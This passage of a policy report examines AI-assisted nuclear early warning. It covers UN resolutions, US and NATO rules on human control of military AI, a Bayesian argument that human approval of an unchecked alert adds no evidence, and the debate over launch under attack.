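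In an earlier committee vote, 118 states supported the draft, 9 opposed it and 44 abstained (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution (RSIS, *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, 2026), and the United States voted against it (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The countries whose warning systems matter most therefore did not accept even its general demand.

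The General Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that member states had also met in Geneva in June for the first UN consultation on military AI more generally. That meeting took place under a separate resolution.

### Rules for other weapons and military AI

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, governs autonomy in American weapons. It calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The appropriate level can vary, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Without the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, it lets supervised automatic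 weapons defend bases and ships against attacks that leave little time to react.

The directive applies to weapon systems, so it may not cover warning software that only informs a commander, even if the commander fires because of its alert. Officials also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, as Tan (2026) discusses in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

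Trump's June memorandum ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum calls for AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. An operator who can switch off a warning system has some of this control, but may be unable to tell whether its latest alert is true.

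Specialists disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from careful governance to rapid adoption, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the administration as more cautious than before. The memorandum partly supports both readings because it orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adoption and to develop common testing methods.

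The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI that does not do quite what its users intend). One of its main projects is a network of AI agents for battle management and decision support. The targeting doctrine revised in April says that people initiate actions in current practice, but it also forecasts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Neither the doctrine's forecast nor the official's statement specifies how much evidence that human must see.

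The Senate committee's more specific draft would require weapons to give their operators adequate monitoring data, allow people to intervene, and record how the system selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures and near misses, which could provide some of the track record that warning systems lack. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check performance under realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

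NATO's principles for military AI include accountability, explainability, traceability, reliability and governability. Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and shut a system down. Traceability could help an analyst find the sources behind an alert. But the principles are general commitments and do not require a minimum number of independent sources or set aside time to check an alert.

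### How a person can approve an unchecked alert

A government can obey a rule requiring a human decision even if nobody has checked the alert that prompted the decision. Suppose a model combines satellite and radar data and reports an attack with a score of 0.98. The crew cannot see the separate readings and forwards the result. The president sees the same score and orders a launch, which officers carry out by hand. This process satisfies both the US–China statement and Section 1638 because people made and executed the decision, even though the launch depended on the alert as completely as an automatic launch would have.

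Bayes' rule shows why adding people does not necessarily add evidence:

odds after approval = odds before approval × P(approve | attack) / P(approve | no attack)

Both probabilities apply only after the system has raised an alert. If the person approving it has no other information, they are equally likely to approve a true alert and a false one, so the fraction is 1. An alert with a 1.8 per cent chance of being true would still have that chance after ten such people approved it. A reluctant leader who rejected half of all alerts would halve the number of mistaken launches, but the alerts they approved would be no more likely to be true.

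Human approval can be more informative if the person approving has evidence besides the alert. If an officer approves 90 per cent of true alerts and 10 per cent of false ones, approval raises the odds that an alert is true ninefold, which takes the probability from 1.8 to about 14 per cent. Petrov's knowledge of his system's faults was weak evidence of this kind.

Agahi cites an example from conventional war, the 28 February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. She links it to the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The Pentagon announced an investigation, and her explanation is not an official finding.

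A rule could address the problem by requiring the officer who forwards an alert to name evidence that did not pass through the same sensors or software, or to state that there is none. This would take a few seconds. Dual phenomenology serves much the same purpose in American missile warning, but none of the public laws and policies described above requires it.

### Whether to stop planning to launch under attack

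Leaders depend most on an alert if they plan to fire nuclear missiles before the incoming ones land. This is usually called launch under attack, or launch on warning, although some specialists reserve "launch under attack" for cases with stronger confirmation. The United States keeps the option mainly because of its roughly 400 land-based missiles, which sit in silos at known locations. In 2013 President Obama ordered the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans but keep the ability to do it.

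Critics such as William Perry, a former US defence secretary, want the United States to give up the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning of an attack. Submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos, so the president could wait to retaliate until warheads had landed and the attack was certain. A false alarm would then not lead to war.

The table of responses sets the benefit of launching before impact at 1,000. If submarines guarantee retaliation anyway, the benefit is only the value of the land-based missiles that would otherwise be lost. With a benefit of 100, the minimum probability rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which hardly any alert could meet.

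Defenders of the option to launch before enemy warheads arrive argue that it helps prevent an attack, because an enemy who knows the silos may be empty by then has less to gain by striking them. Waiting could also allow the first explosions to kill the president or cut communications with the submarines. The submarines might also become easier to find. A promise to wait would be hard to verify, so the other side might keep planning for a quick launch.

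Russia keeps more of its nuclear force on land than the United States does, and China has fewer missile submarines, so each might lose more by waiting to launch. A country can more easily give up the option of launching on warning if its forces and leaders can survive a first strike. Other countries would first need mobile missiles, better-protected command centres and more reliable communications.

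The president could also keep the ability to launch before impact but remove that option from the standard set officers present during an alert. Officers would prepare surviving forces, move leaders to safety and continue checking the alert, and an early launch would need a separate request. This would reduce the pressure to treat an early launch as the expected response, but it would protect less well than a firm ban because a frightened president could still ask for the launch.
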